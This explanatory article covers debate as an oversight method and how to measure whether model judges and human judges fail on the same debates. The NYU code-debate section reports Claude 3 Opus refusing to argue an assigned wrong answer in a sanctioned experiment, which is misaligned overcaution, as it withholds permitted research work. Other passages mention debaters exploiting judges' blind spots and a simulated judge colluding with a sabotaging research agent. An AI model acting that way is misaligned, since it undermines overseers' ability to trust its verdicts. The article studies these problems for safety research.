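# Do model judges and human judges fail on the same debates? How to measure shared errors

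## What it means for two judges to fail on the same debates

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and chooses between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presented debate as a way to train AI systems, with a person as the judge. Many later experiments have used a language model as the judge instead. How much those experiments reveal about human judges depends on whether models and people misjudge the same debates. Two judges can have the same accuracy while failing on different debates.

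### Debate and consultancy

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely heavily on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only if the raters can recognise a good answer. Otherwise, it rewards answers that merely sound right. Debate addresses this by giving the judge a second expert with a motive to expose the first one's mistakes.

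In the original version, both debaters state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides who gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left experiments to determine whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a small example in which people play both debaters and the judge. The debaters can see a photograph of a puppy and the judge cannot. One debater argues, truthfully, that the animal is a dog, and marks a rectangle around what she calls a long, floppy ear. Her opponent marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. She replies that an ear at that angle would need a head beside it, and that the picture has only bricks there.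 He says the animal is behind the bricks. She answers that the bricks would then cut across the ear at a certain spot, where the colour is in fact uniform. He resigns, and the judge's verdict is "dog". The experimenters know that the animal is a dog, so a verdict of "cat" would have been an error.

The experiment requires a known answer, because without one the experimenter could not tell which verdicts were errors. In eventual use, nobody will be able to look up the answer. Irving and Askell add that the wrong answer must be plausible, that the debaters must know more than the judge, and that the judge must be able to check at least something. In the photograph game, each debater may reveal a single pixel at the end, which is the only thing they contribute that cannot be a lie.

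Researchers have mostly replaced the photograph with a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verbatim quotations, which on average could reveal at most 1.8% of the story per round. Because the stories are invented, judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of the debates they began with a confidence between 45% and 55% in either answer.

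The same study introduced consultancy, now the usual comparison condition. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and in half the sessions the assigned answer is wrong. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text allowance so that the judge would get as much argument per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback, with an adviser who is as likely to mislead as to inform. Their human judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The gap shows some benefit from having an opponent. However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) caution in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

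### Why researchers use model judges

Human verdicts take time and money to collect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid each participant a base rate of $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, which produced one verdict on one debate. At that rate, their 400 completed sessions cost $1,800 before bonuses and yielded 369 usable verdicts after exclusions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger study that took over a thousand hours of annotators' time. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training phase and a test.

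A language model reads a transcript in seconds, and researchers can run it on the same transcript again with no memory of the first reading. Khan and colleagues used this to show their model judges every debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time, because the models strongly favoured the debater in one of the two positions. A person who has already read a debate cannot come to it fresh. Researchers can also collect far more verdicts from models than from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 from models, roughly 150 for every human one.

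With this much capacity, a researcher can vary the number of rounds, the debaters, the judge and the subject, and still have enough verdicts to compare the results. Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, in about five million model calls. Their abstract describes the models as "stand-ins for human judges". They give lower cost and faster iteration as the reasons for using models, and list the absence of human participants among the study's limitations. The same assumption appears in a slide deck from the year before, *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), where a line on early training experiments calls model judges a likely "good proxy for humans during training".

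In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues anticipated that human time would be short. They suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, letting it judge most of the debates, and showing the same debate to both the model and a human to measure how closely their verdicts matched. Kenton and colleagues instead prompted existing models to choose an answer, without first training them to predict human verdicts. Such a model may well resemble a human judge, but it was not trained to do so, so the resemblance needs checking.

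Some studies don't need the model judge to resemble human judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model judges a stronger model's mathematical work, and its verdicts supply the reward in training. The experiment simulates a future in which an older model supervises the training of its successor, so the weaker model is the intended supervisor. Its errors matter regardless of how a person would have judged the same solutions. The comparison with people becomes necessary when a researcher uses a result from a model judge to draw a conclusion about human supervision.

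### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a human judge and a model judge read the same debate and each choose between two answers, one of which is known to be correct. Both judges may be right, only the human may be wrong, only the model may be wrong, or both may be wrong. The debate is a shared error if both are wrong. Because there are only two answers, both judges must then have chosen the same one.

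A study that uses the model as a stand-in for a human judge counts a failure that this human judge would have avoided when only the model is wrong, which makes debate look less safe than it is. When only the human is wrong, the study misses a failure. That mistake is worse for safety research, and researchers can't detect it from the model's record alone.

If a human judge and a model judge each err on 40 of 200 debates, both are 80% accurate, but their errors could overlap completely, partly or not at all. If the errors are independent, a model error on a debate doesn't change the chance that the human errs on it too. The human should then fail on the model's 40 bad debates at the usual rate of one in five, which gives 8 shared errors on average.

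| Outcome | No shared errors | Independent errors | All errors shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 120 | 128 | 160 |
| Only the human wrong | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Only the model wrong | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Both wrong (shared errors) | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Total debates | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Debates with the same verdict | 60% | 68% | 100% |

Every column describes two judges with the same accuracy. In the first column, the human judges all 40 of the model's failed debates correctly, so studying those debates wouldn't show where the human fails. In the last column, the two judges fail on exactly the same debates. We therefore can't infer from equal accuracy how much the judges' errors overlap.

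Agreement between verdicts is a poor substitute for a count of shared errors, as the bottom row shows. Two judges whose errors are unrelated still give the same verdict in 68% of these debates, mostly because both are usually right. This expected agreement rises with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image recognition, calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently agree on 90.5% of the items. If a model judge and a human judge were that accurate, matching verdicts in nine debates out of ten would be no evidence of shared failures. Statistics such as error correlation (φ) and error consistency (κ) account for this expected agreement.

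Low overlap between human and machine errors does occur in practice. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition system, on the same pictures. The networks' errors overlapped closely with one another's, but their overlap with people's errors was little above chance. Because the study used pictures and an older kind of system, it does not settle anything about language models reading arguments, but it shows that researchers cannot take the overlap for granted.

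If the only aim is to estimate how often people choose correctly in this set of 200 debates, the model in the first column gives the right figure. But that figure stops being a safe guide once the debates change, and training changes them. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Debaters that train against a model will look for the model's blind spots. If people have different ones, the model's accuracy may fall while theirs holds up, and a method that protects the model from exploitation may not protect people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda treats systematic human error as an open problem and lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among its sources.

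### The same debates and the same kinds of argument

A shared error shows that two judges chose the wrong answer in the same debate, but not what misled them. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that different procedures can produce identical output, including identical errors. Their example is two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list.

Two judges can fail on the same debate because the honest debater made a weak case. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of their human judges' errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A transcript with that omission would probably mislead a model too, so the shared error would be little evidence of a weakness the judges have in common. In the same analysis, 33% of the errors involved a judge who had ended the session too early. A judge who receives a finished transcript,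 as model judges often do, cannot make that mistake.

Even when rhetoric causes both errors, it can mislead the two judges in different ways. Liu and colleagues tested four styles of argument on human judges: anchoring the judge on an early framing of the case, needless length, specialist jargon, and logical fallacies. If a debater defends the wrong answer at length and in jargon, the jargon may persuade the human while the length persuades the model. The table would show one shared error, but cutting the speech to half its length might correct the model's verdict and not the human's.

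Two judges can also share a weakness and still fail on different debates. Suppose jargon sways both a human judge and a model judge. The human is a nurse, who sees through empty medical jargon but is persuaded by the legal kind, while the model is persuaded only by the medical kind. On a set of medical and legal debates, they might not share a single error. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some biases of model judges resemble human biases and others differ. Both kinds of judge have been found to prefer longer answers. Whether they fail on the same debates may therefore have to be answered separately for each kind of argument.

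The two questions also need different evidence. To count shared errors, a researcher needs only a set of debates with known answers and both judges' verdicts on them. To find out whether jargon misleads both judges, the researcher has to add jargon to one side's speeches, leave the evidence unchanged, and see whether each judge's verdicts change. Counting errors would miss part of the effect, because jargon can also help the honest debater. If a judge picks the true culprit in a detective story because the accusation sounded professional, the verdict is still correct, and the debate may well go in the "both right" row. Liu and colleagues therefore applied each style sometimes to the side defending the correct answer and sometimes to its opponent, and measured how far the verdicts moved towards the side that used it.

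## Choosing the claim that the comparison has to support

A model judge can be a useful stand-in for human judges without resembling them in every respect. How closely it must resemble them depends on which of three main conclusions a researcher wants to draw about human judges. Evidence for one conclusion does not establish the others.

| Claim | What the researcher concludes about people | Evidence needed |
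|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The protocol that works best for the model also works best for people | Accuracy of both kinds of judge under several protocols |
| Shared failure | People rarely fail on debates that the model judges correctly | Verdicts from both kinds of judge on the same debates, with known answers |
| Robustness | If trained debaters cannot fool the model, they will not fool people | Human verdicts on debates by optimised debaters |

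### Ranking protocols

Kenton and colleagues mainly compare protocols. Their model judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy across all the tasks when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with having the judge answer without help, debate improved accuracy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but it brought little or no advantage on the other tasks.

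To extend the first result to people, a researcher has to show that people also do better with debate than with consultancy, regardless of which debates each judge gets wrong. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study did better with debate. A model that scored 80% in debates and 70% in consultancies would produce the same ranking, even if it never failed on the same transcript as a person. The rankings can differ, though. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models.

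Outside debate, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five model judges with human votes on 4,000 contests between nine AI systems. Median agreement on individual contests was low, at 0.217 after correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rankings matched better. The median judge put 6 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from people, while the two best judges reversed only 2 pairs and the worst reversed 15.

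A judge can therefore rank systems fairly well while agreeing poorly with people on individual cases, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also simulated judges that disagreed with people at random, and every real judge's ranking agreement fell within the simulated range. So with nine systems, the ranking alone cannot show whether a judge's disagreements with people are random or lean in a consistent direction. Debate experiments usually compare fewer than nine protocols, and with only two, a judge that ranks them by coin toss will match the human order half the time.

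The choice of protocols matters as well as their number. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, warns that a large and varied set of systems raises the correlation between human and model rankings even if the model cannot tell the best systems apart. Including an obviously bad protocol in a debate study would raise the correlation in the same way. A more demanding test would include protocols of similar quality and compare how much each one helps people and how much it helps the model.

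### Human errors that the model does not make

A researcher who relies on the shared-failure claim reasons that if the model judged a debate correctly, a person probably would too. We can test this reasoning by measuring the human error rate on the debates that the model judged correctly, which we call the residual human error.

In the earlier example of 200 debates, each judge is wrong on 40, so the model is right on 160. If the errors are independent, the human is wrong on 32 of those 160, or 20%. That is also the human's error rate on all 200 debates, so knowing that the model was right doesn't help predict whether the human was. If the two judges share all their errors, the human makes no mistakes on the 160. If they share none, the human is wrong on 40 of the 160, or 25%, so the human is slightly more likely than usual to be wrong when the model is right.

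The general formula needs three quantities, each a fraction of all the debates: the human error rate h, the model error rate m, and the rate of shared errors s. The human alone is wrong on h − s of the debates, and the model is right on 1 − m. Therefore:

residual human error = (h − s) / (1 − m)

Error correlation (φ), whose calculation comes later, fixes the rate of shared errors once we know the two error rates: s = hm + φ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m)). The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess. Substituting this into the formula gives:

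residual human error = h − φ√(h(1 − h)m / (1 − m))

When the two judges have the same error rate, the square root equals h and the formula simplifies to h(1 − φ). With both judges at 20% error, the residual is 20% when φ = 0, 10% when φ = 0.5 and 0 when φ = 1. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a person would misjudge one in ten of the debates that the model judges correctly.

The situation is worse when the model is more accurate than people, because it makes too few errors to share all of theirs. The next table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 debates, 200 of which people misjudge. "Complete overlap" means that people also misjudge every debate the model misjudges.

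| Model's error rate | Debates the model gets right | Human errors among these if errors are independent | Human errors among these with complete overlap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 800 | 160 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10% | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 (11.1%) |
| 5% | 950 | 190 (20%) | 150 (15.8%) |
| 1% | 990 | 198 (20%) | 190 (19.2%) |

A model with a 5% error rate fails on 50 of the 1,000 debates. Even if people fail on all 50, their other 150 failures are among the 950 debates the model got right, which leaves a residual error rate of 15.8%. The model's failures would therefore include at most a quarter of the human ones. More debates of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not lower the residual. Even with all 50 failures shared, the correlation φ would be only about 0.46, because φ cannot reach 1 when the two error rates differ.

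A more accurate model can therefore be a worse stand-in for human judges. A researcher could choose a weaker model with an error rate close to that of people, but its additional errors would have to fall on the debates that people misjudge. A model that is wrong on 400 of the 1,000 debates might cover all 200 human errors, but at least half of its errors would be false alarms, on debates that people judge correctly.

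### Debates that someone has optimised

The residual human error is an average over a particular set of debates. It can be small just because that set has few arguments that mislead people but not the model. Suppose the residual is 2%, and all of these errors involve a misleading percentage that the model checks and people take on trust. Training a debater on human verdicts would reward it for putting such a percentage into every debate. The human error rate could then rise far above 2% while the model kept judging correctly.

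An experiment with only a model judge would not reveal this weakness, because its debaters would gain nothing from misleading percentages. To support the robustness claim, researchers need human verdicts on debates by optimised debaters, including some optimised against people. A later section covers such tests.

### What debate theory assumes about people

Theoretical work on debate also depends on how often people are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims. The opponent either disputes one of these or objects that the argument would fail if just a few of them were false. After several rounds, a human judges a single small claim.

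In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when at most half do. She must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support (1/6 divided by 2/3). Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by picking one of those at random, and repeating the procedure raises that chance. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the best previous protocol offered one only on average. However, a person still has to judge the chosen paper correctly.

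Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory treats human judgment as a black box that returns an answer to each question. They prove that, for this class of problems, no protocol that treats people this way can do substantially better than theirs, and conclude that further progress requires relaxing the assumption. Knowing where people go wrong might be one way to relax it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly allows for human mistakes when a person checks the claims of a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

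Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explicitly assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Irving then changes the debate rules so that Bob may overrule the human's answers, provided that his rule for doing so would apply to no more than a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on that scale.

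In a comment on the proposal, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that people would have to answer have no known correct answer to compare theirs with. Irving replied with two suggestions:

- Researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and more time. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε, if the researchers also know what mix of questions people will face. Irving concedes that this is hard to know.
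- Developers can raise ε until the method stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it slightly. Irving describes this option as one that "isn't amazing".

The first suggestion should catch errors caused by haste or lack of knowledge, but it would miss any error that the expert teams share with everyone else. The second finds the largest allowance for human error that developers can make, but it doesn't measure human error, which may exceed that allowance. Wei Dai's objection therefore still applies to questions where even the best available human answers may be systematically wrong.

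Another difficulty, which Irving raises in the original post, is that the error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but if trained debaters steer half of all debates to questions in that 1%, the error rate on the questions people actually judge would be about 50%. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, so they can at least test people on those.

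Wei Dai made a related point in an online comment on a safety argument published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Debate might push human judges, or models that simulate them, towards questions unlike any they have met, and both might then fail. Irving broadly agreed and proposed looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions drift too far from familiar ones. He acknowledged that such a protocol would be uncompetitive if too many important questions were unfamiliar.

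Researchers who use a model judge still need to know ε. They can estimate human error on one kind of debate from debates of that kind with known answers. Extending the estimate to new debates using model verdicts alone works only if the shared-failure claim holds for those debates too, and checking that requires more human verdicts.

### The stand-in in a safety case

The safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies directly on a simulated human judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to give correct answers.

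Buhl and colleagues argue that winning debaters will be mostly correct by imagining a procedure too large to run, which would expand every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human or simulated judge about each branch. Debate is a way to reach the same result with less work. The argument works only if the procedure's own answers are mostly true, and that depends on the quality of the judgments fed into it, a condition they call "good human input".

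They divide this condition into two claims. One is that human judges' systematic error, measured against reality, stays within some limit. The other is that the simulated judge's systematic error, measured against human judges, also stays within a limit. They expect random errors to average out during training. Neither limit has a number yet, and their list of unsolved problems includes how low the human error must be.

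For the first claim, they propose trial debates, comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics, and checks for known biases. They note that good performance in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and that people may have undiscovered biases.

The second claim is closely related to whether a model can stand in for people. Here Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that a simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps by colluding with the system being trained. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception. A judge could pass those tests and still have different blind spots from people because it reads arguments differently. Comparing human and model verdicts on the same debates would provide evidence of whether it does.

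The comparison would need careful interpretation, because a simulated judge can differ from people by being more accurate. Under the second claim, that difference would count as error, even though it would improve the training signal. For a researcher who uses the model to predict how well people would judge, the difference is a defect because the model no longer shows where people fail.

### Second judges and juries

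Shared errors are desirable in a stand-in but not in a second judge, whose job is to catch the first judge's mistakes. In the example of 200 debates, suppose a developer accepts only the verdicts on which the human and the model agree. If their errors are independent, they agree on 136 debates and are wrong on 8 of these, or 5.9%. If they share all their errors, they agree on every debate and are wrong on 40 of the 200, so the second judge catches no mistakes. If they share no errors, every verdict they agree on is correct. A model that fails as a stand-in because its errors fall on different debates may therefore make a good second judge.

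Panels made up only of models often gain less than their size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 cases with trusted answers. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

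equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × mean error correlation)

For ten judges, the result is about 3.5. It measures how precisely the panel's votes estimate an average error rate. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

Greater accuracy did not make the judges more independent. Three leading models from different companies each judged 91% to 93% of the same 400 cases correctly, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. In the same study, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the smaller models' errors. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar limit among small models, where the best three-judge panel was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

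Human panels seem to retain more independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to do a related reasoning task. By the same formula, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, while ten labels drawn at random from human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison may overstate human independence, because the majority of those annotators also defined the correct answer. It is still a reason not to treat nine models that agree as nine separate predictions of what people would decide, since the models may all be making a mistake that people would not make.

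Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge a debate together, as a partial remedy for systematic human error. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If three jurors are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. But a shared bias can make the jury worse than a single juror. If a certain kind of argument misleads each juror 60% of the time, the majority of three jurors is wrong on 65% of the debates that use it, and the majority of eleven is wrong on 75%.

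An average over all debates can hide a weakness that most judges share, and a debater needs only one such weakness to find an argument that wins their votes. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that more of the panel's failures came from judges that strongly preferred whichever response appeared in a certain position. The majority's verdicts became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of the number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

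## Collecting human and model verdicts on the same debates

If a person and a model read different debates, or start with different knowledge, their verdicts may differ for reasons that have little to do with how they judge arguments. Researchers have to address this before collecting verdicts, because they can't correct most of it statistically afterward.

### The same text and the same task

The first step is to generate all the debates and then leave the text unchanged. A fixed number of rounds and a word limit keep the transcripts short enough for people to read closely. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, and Khan and colleagues capped the whole transcript at 900 words.

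The researcher should also check the answer key. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of their human judges' errors in debates to faulty questions, which either rested on a false assumption or had an official answer that was plainly wrong. Two judges who both spot the flaw in such a question will both be marked wrong, so a bad answer key creates shared errors that neither judge really made.

Human and model judges need the same information and instructions. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, neither the people nor the models had the original story, and both had to pick the side accusing the true culprit. Other conditions differed. People did a practice round with feedback, spent a minimum time on each speech and earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict. The models received the whole debate in one prompt and had to give their verdict first, then a reason of at most 25 words.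 A model may judge worse when it has to answer before explaining.

Giving human judges feedback during the experiment creates another mismatch with model judges. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate to help them improve. A person's fortieth verdict then reflects more practice than their first, while a model starts afresh each time. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, which is better for comparing people with models.

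### Confidence, repetition and speaking order

Judges should report their confidence in each verdict, so that researchers can tell a near guess from a confident mistake. Human and model judges should use the same scale, preferably a probability. Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale for people and a five-point scale for models, so their ratings don't match up directly. Even on a shared scale, 90% may mean different things for people and models. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were underconfident and model judges were overconfident.

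One human verdict per debate is too few, because people differ so much. Among the ten observers in *More Accurate, Less Human*, error consistency (κ) between pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model compared with only one of them might look very human or hardly human, depending on the person.

A model's verdicts can also vary between runs if its settings allow randomness. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts by the same model on the same debate, accuracy rose by four percentage points, so some of the model's single-run errors were due to chance. Three runs were enough for most of the gain. Carro and colleagues ran their commercial models at temperature 0, which removes most of this randomness. At that setting, repeating an identical prompt adds little, and changing the speaking order is a better test of whether a verdict is stable.

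Speaking order can affect judges' accuracy. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story was shown in only one order, with two stories per order, so part of the gap may come from differences between the stories. Showing every debate in both orders would have separated the effect of order from the effect of the story.

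Kenton and colleagues found that using both answer orders had little effect on their model judges' accuracy, but answer order could still affect which debates the judges get wrong. If reversing the order turns ten correct verdicts into errors and ten errors into correct verdicts, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed.

Researchers can swap the order of the debaters in a transcript only if the debaters wrote each round simultaneously, as in the studies by Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues. In a sequential debate the second speech answers the first, so the swapped version would make no sense. The researcher has to generate a new debate with the roles exchanged and treat it as a separate item. Half the human judges should read one order and half the other. The researcher should compare each group's verdicts with the model's verdicts on the same order.

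### Judges who ask questions

In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge comments after each round, reports a confidence that the debaters can see, and decides when to stop. Two judges who start with the same question will therefore end up with different debates. Suppose a human judge asks about a suspicious quotation and the honest debater shows that it is misleading. A model judge that doesn't ask won't see that explanation, and may choose the wrong answer. Its error then reflects the questions it asked, or luck, as well as its ability to weigh arguments.

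The remedy is to have the other judge read the finished transcript. In a static debate, neither judge intervenes and both read the same text. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. For static consultancy, a model questioned the consultant and a person judged the resulting transcript. In a comparison of errors, the questioner should be neither of the judges, because the transcript would otherwise address one judge's doubts and ignore the other's.

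Reusing a debate that a person judged interactively is also risky because people reveal their opinions as they go. When Khan and colleagues trained a model on earlier human debates, they removed the judge's last comment because it often contained a remark such as "I'm leaning towards A". A model that defers to such remarks will copy the person's mistakes, and the two will seem to share a weakness. Deleting the comments helps, but the debaters' replies may still show what the judge doubted. The transcript also stops where the original judge was satisfied. Debates that are static from the start avoid both problems, but they cannot show whether people and models would ask different questions.

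### Answers the judge already knows

A model may be right because its training data included the answer, so each new model needs to be checked for this. Michael and colleagues warned that the stories they used, which are in the public domain, were probably in GPT-4's training data. Khan and colleagues checked by asking for an answer without any debate. Their model judge was right 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and people were right 60% of the time.

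Prior knowledge is a much larger problem with questions about the real world. Carro and colleagues used scientific and technological developments that few of the public know about. Before any debate, the commercial models in the study chose the correct statement in about 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 41% for people. The human figure is low partly because the study balanced participants with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Even so, a correct verdict from one of these models after the debate is weak evidence about how it handles misleading arguments. If its errors overlap little with people's, that may be because it knows more facts.

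Participants' own knowledge can also make human supervision look better than it is. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people answering difficult questions with a language model's help did better than either the people or the model could alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy raises accuracy without requiring anyone to spot a bad argument.

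To guard against prior knowledge, researchers can collect a verdict and a probability from both judges before the debate, then analyse separately the debates on which neither judge started with the answer. A correct first verdict doesn't prove that a judge knew the answer, since a guess between two answers is right half the time. It is better to keep debates on which both judges began near 50%, because keeping only those on which both were initially wrong would favour questions about which people hold false beliefs. The human judges began near 50% in almost all of Michael and colleagues' debates.

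This restriction can exclude most of the debates. If a model starts out right on 85% of questions and people on 41%, and their errors are independent, both start out wrong on only about 9% (15% of 59%), which would leave about 18 of 200 debates.

Asking first may also change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Researchers can test for this by skipping the initial question for a random half of the participants. A model judge may not recall a story from the question alone but may recognise it once a debater quotes a passage. Researchers can avoid this problem by using texts written after the model's training.

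### Hidden texts, open knowledge and the NYU code debates

Kenton and colleagues used hidden-text tasks, where only the debaters can read the article. They also used open-knowledge tasks, such as mathematics or general science, where everyone has the same information and the debaters' advantage is that they are more capable. One set of very difficult science questions appeared in both forms, with and without an article explaining the answer, so researchers could change only the kind of advantage while keeping the questions the same.

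Hidden texts suit a study of shared errors because human and model judges usually both start without the relevant knowledge. But a hidden text only gives the debaters more information than the judge, and people will also have to supervise AI systems that reason better than they do. Open-knowledge tasks come closer to testing supervision across that reasoning gap, but it is hard to find a model that knows as little as the human judges and can still follow the arguments.

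*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, from the NYU Alignment Research Group, describes an attempt to create a large gap in expertise. Judges who could not program saw a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. They could search the web. In each of two pilots, five people judged two debates and two consultancies apiece, drawn from the same four questions.

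| Pilot | Correct in debates | Correct in consultancies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier questions, GPT-4 Turbo arguing | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder questions, Claude 3 Opus arguing | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The judges made only one mistake in 20 consultancies. This was a bad sign, because a skilled consultant assigned the wrong answer should often mislead someone who can't read code. The models were poor at defending wrong answers. For example, one function counted the sentences that begin with "I", and a consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contains one. It appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and the judge took the vagueness as a sign of a false answer.

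Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for the wrong answer if its instructions mentioned misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. Harder questions reduced the refusals but also led the honest debater to make more mistakes. When the team gave honest and dishonest debaters different prompts, their style or formatting revealed which was which. Some judges were less ignorant than intended, and one worked through a function step by step. The team dropped the project in that form but did not count it as evidence against debate, because the pilots had never produced persuasive dishonest experts.

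The team also considered using a model as the judge. A better judge is more likely to know the answer already, so the model would have to simulate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming, which is hard for any model standing in for non-experts.

### How many debates and how many people

Good judges make few errors, which makes shared errors hard to measure precisely. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 88% accurate. At that rate, 200 debates with one human verdict each yield about 24 human errors. If the model is wrong on 12 of those 24 debates, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on them runs from about 31% to 69%.

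Shared errors can be even rarer than either judge's own errors. If the human error rate is 12%, the model's is 24%, and the errors are independent, about 6 shared errors are expected in 200 debates (200 × 0.12 × 0.24), though chance could produce anything from 2 to 11. With an error correlation (φ) of 0.3, the expected number is 14, with a range of about 7 to 21. Finding nine shared errors would therefore be consistent with either case.

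Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of judges in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Even with 400 items, the confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 items per judge and an accuracy of about 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%. Estimates also tend to be too low when errors are very rare.

Their simulation is easy to adapt for planning a debate study. One simulated judge is right or wrong at random, with a chosen accuracy. The second judge copies the first judge's result with a set probability and is otherwise right or wrong independently. If the two accuracies are equal, κ equals the copying probability. Running the simulation thousands of times with the planned number of debates shows how much the estimates of κ would vary.

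With a fixed budget, a researcher must choose between more debates and more people per debate. At Liu and colleagues' base rate of $4.50 per verdict, 1,000 human verdicts cost $4,500. The next table compares four ways to divide them among debates, assuming that two people's errors on the same debate have a correlation of 0.2. The third column gives the total number of equivalent independent judges, found by applying the formula to each debate and adding the results. The last column gives the standard error of the error rate for a single debate that half of all people would misjudge.

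| Debates | People per debate | Equivalent independent verdicts | Standard error for one debate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 points |
| 500 | 2 | 833 | 35 points |
| 200 | 5 | 556 | 22 points |
| 50 | 20 | 208 | 11 points |

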